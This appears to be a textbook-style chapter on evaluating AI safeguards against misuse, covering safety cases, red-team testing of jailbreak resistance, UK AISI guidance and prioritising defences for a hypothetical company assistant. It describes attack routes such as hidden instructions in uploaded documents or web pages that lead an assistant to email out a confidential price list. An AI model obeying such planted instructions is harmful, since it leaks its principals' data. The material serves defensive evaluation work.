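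Work factor is harder to estimate for attacks that people can copy. UK AISI's automated attack on classifiers took months to develop but was then cheap to run. An estimate based only on the first attacker's effort would be far too high for later attackers. The estimate also has to fit the attacker. A bored employee might give up after an hour, but a competitor who wants the price list might pay someone to work for a month.

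### From test results to a safety case

Test results alone don't establish that a product is safe enough to release. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in other industries write them, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard. The paper distinguishes arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause a harm from arguments that safeguards will stop people from using an ability the model has.

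Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present an argument of the second kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer sells access to a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and replies, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily repairs.

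Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Each tester then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester has completed against the time spent evading safeguards. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the main test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

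This saves effort, but it assumes that a ban only delays an attacker. A real ban might also reveal which messages triggered it, or make a nervous attacker give up. A developer could check the assumption by running a smaller test with real bans.

The developer then estimates how much the delay reduces harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

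The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying, and safeguards make the same progress take longer. If a novice completes Q requests a day with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

Suppose that half of all novices give up after 30 days and the rest after 60, and that the safeguards double the time everything takes. A novice who spends 60 days against the safeguards then gets as far as one who spends 30 days with an unprotected model. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

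| | Gives up after 30 days | Gives up after 60 days | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Unprotected model | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Model with safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected model would lead to 0.34 extra successes a year, or about one every three years. With the safeguards, it would lead to about one every 15 years. The developer releases the model only if the added risk is below a limit it set in advance.

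Testing continues after release, because someone may find and share a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of all safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a developer who promised to respond within a month would have enough time.

The company assistant has no such margin, because one email can leak the price list in seconds. Clymer and colleagues leave harms this fast as an open problem. For these harms, the firm has to rely on stopping the first attempt.

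### The claims a safety case rests on

A safety case divides its conclusion into smaller claims, so a critic can attack them one at a time. The first two columns of the table give some of the claims in Clymer and colleagues' example and the evidence for them. The third gives one way each claim could be false.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk in only one way | Experts' judgement of ability tests | Nobody listed another route |
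| The test requests resemble real ones | Experts' judgement | Attackers divide the task differently |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | A comparison of the two versions | An update weakens the real ones |
| Testers are more capable than novices | Hiring, pay and access to information | A skilled person shares a method with novices |
| The developer will fix problems within a month | Written policies | The developer can't find a fix and is reluctant to restrict access |

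Much of the evidence is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn against making every assumption pessimistic, because that could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The argument's main advantage is that its weak points are in writing. A reader who doubts the first claim knows that more testing of the classifiers won't resolve the doubt, which is about routes the tests left out.

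### The UK's guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps: stating what the safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether all this is enough. A requirement should also name the attackers. For the company assistant, a requirement might be that no supplier can get the price list by sending a document.

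The guidance distinguishes three kinds of safeguards: those that limit what a user can get from the system, those that keep attackers from using it at all, and those that keep the other safeguards working. At the firm, examples would be the tool gate, the staff login and the process for fixing reported flaws, respectively. A developer that put all its resources into the first kind might have good test results at launch but no way to maintain them.

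UK AISI accepts tests of single components or of all the safeguards combined as evidence. Given the measurements of joint failure, a firm would be unwise to rely only on tests of single components. UK AISI also recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or review it. It would like developers to publish their reasoning, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

The guidance covers users who misuse a model and excludes measures against theft of the model. A firm could follow it closely and still overlook a supplier with a dishonest contract, who isn't a user, or an altered software update, so the table of routes has to include both.

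### Too many routes, and routes that nobody knows about

Even a simple assistant can have too many attack routes to test them all. Six ways in, five ways out and four harms would give 120 combinations, and adding one tool that both reads and sends data would raise that to 168.

The firm can run fewer tests by testing the places where many routes meet. If testers assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, it no longer matters how the attacker got in, so they can test each of the five ways out once and apply the results to all six ways in. The tests will be pessimistic because they ignore any protection from the layers before the model. They also don't help when the text itself is the harm, as with the threatening letter.

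For harmful text, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing an especially easy example of each kind of harm. If testers can't get the model to help with the easiest malicious program, they probably can't get help with harder ones. The firm needs evidence or expert judgement that the example is the easiest, because a wrong choice would make the whole category look safer than it is.

Engineers can't list components they don't know about, but they may find some by monitoring the running system. They can record every address it contacts and every file it opens, then compare the record with their map to look for missing connections. This method misses any connection the system doesn't use during the recording.

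They can also choose defaults that don't depend on a complete list. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. If the assistant can contact only three approved servers, an unknown component can't send data to a fourth, as long as the restriction covers that component and none of the three forwards data elsewhere.

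A firm can also learn about routes from other people's failures. Evtimov and colleagues proposed a shared database of machine learning failures, modelled on the public list of software flaws. It would let a firm add a route to its table without first having an incident of its own. None of these methods can prove that the table is complete, so the firm should also plan how to detect and limit a leak through a route it never listed.

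### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts through uploaded documents and all of them fail. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the firm can be fairly confident that attacks like those succeed less than 1% of the time. It has learned much less about other kinds of attacks, such as the rewriting attack that often got past Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard.

This limit applies to every test, and more attempts of the same kind won't remove it. The firm can make the result more useful by hiring testers who are better than the attackers it expects, giving them at least the resources those attackers would have, and paying them for success, as Clymer and colleagues advise. It can also use several teams with different methods. Where possible, it should replace the question "can anyone persuade the model?" with one that engineers can answer by checking the system,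 such as whether any email can leave without passing through the gate.

### What to fix first, and what to remove

The firm can't fill every empty cell at once, so it should usually start with routes that could do serious damage, take little effort to attack and have few defensive layers. On the company's map, the web request is a good candidate, because a stranger can write a web page and nobody has tested either of the layers on that route. The altered update would take more skill, but it could bypass every layer in the table, so checking where updates come from is also urgent. Retraining the input classifier can wait, since it wouldn't reduce an attacker's best chance of success.

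Past failures can also guide the choice. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a trial on Windows 8 that selected program files using stack traces, which are records of the code running when a program crashed. The selected files were 48.4% of the total but contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. This would work less well for an AI assistant, because a model that follows a hidden instruction doesn't crash. Records of blocked tool calls and unusual network requests might be a better guide.

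Evtimov and colleagues' experience suggests looking closely at the parts that check whether an input is valid. In the systems they examined, these were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected, partly because there were fewer examples to work with. One standard dataset for detecting faked voice recordings had 18,000 samples, while one for recognising speech had over 65,000.

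Sometimes the best repair is to remove a component. Cryptosmith summarises Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism as the idea that a simple design is easier to test and validate. If the display stopped loading images from outside the firm, the route through image links would disappear, along with its two empty cells, and staff would lose very little. A filter for suspicious links would keep the feature, but engineers would have to retest the filter after every change to the display.

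Removing a feature makes most sense when few people need it, the possible damage is large, and no simple rule can separate safe uses from dangerous ones. Document upload fails the first condition, because summarising contracts is one of the assistant's main uses. If the firm turned it off, some employees would probably paste contracts into a public chatbot, where the firm has no gate. The firm would do better to keep uploads and summarise them in a session that can't send email or open private files.

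A defence can also be worth removing if it refuses honest requests or leaks information and stops no attacks that the other layers miss. The firm should test it against more than one kind of attack before deciding, because a defence that is useless against one may help against another, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's priming prompt did.
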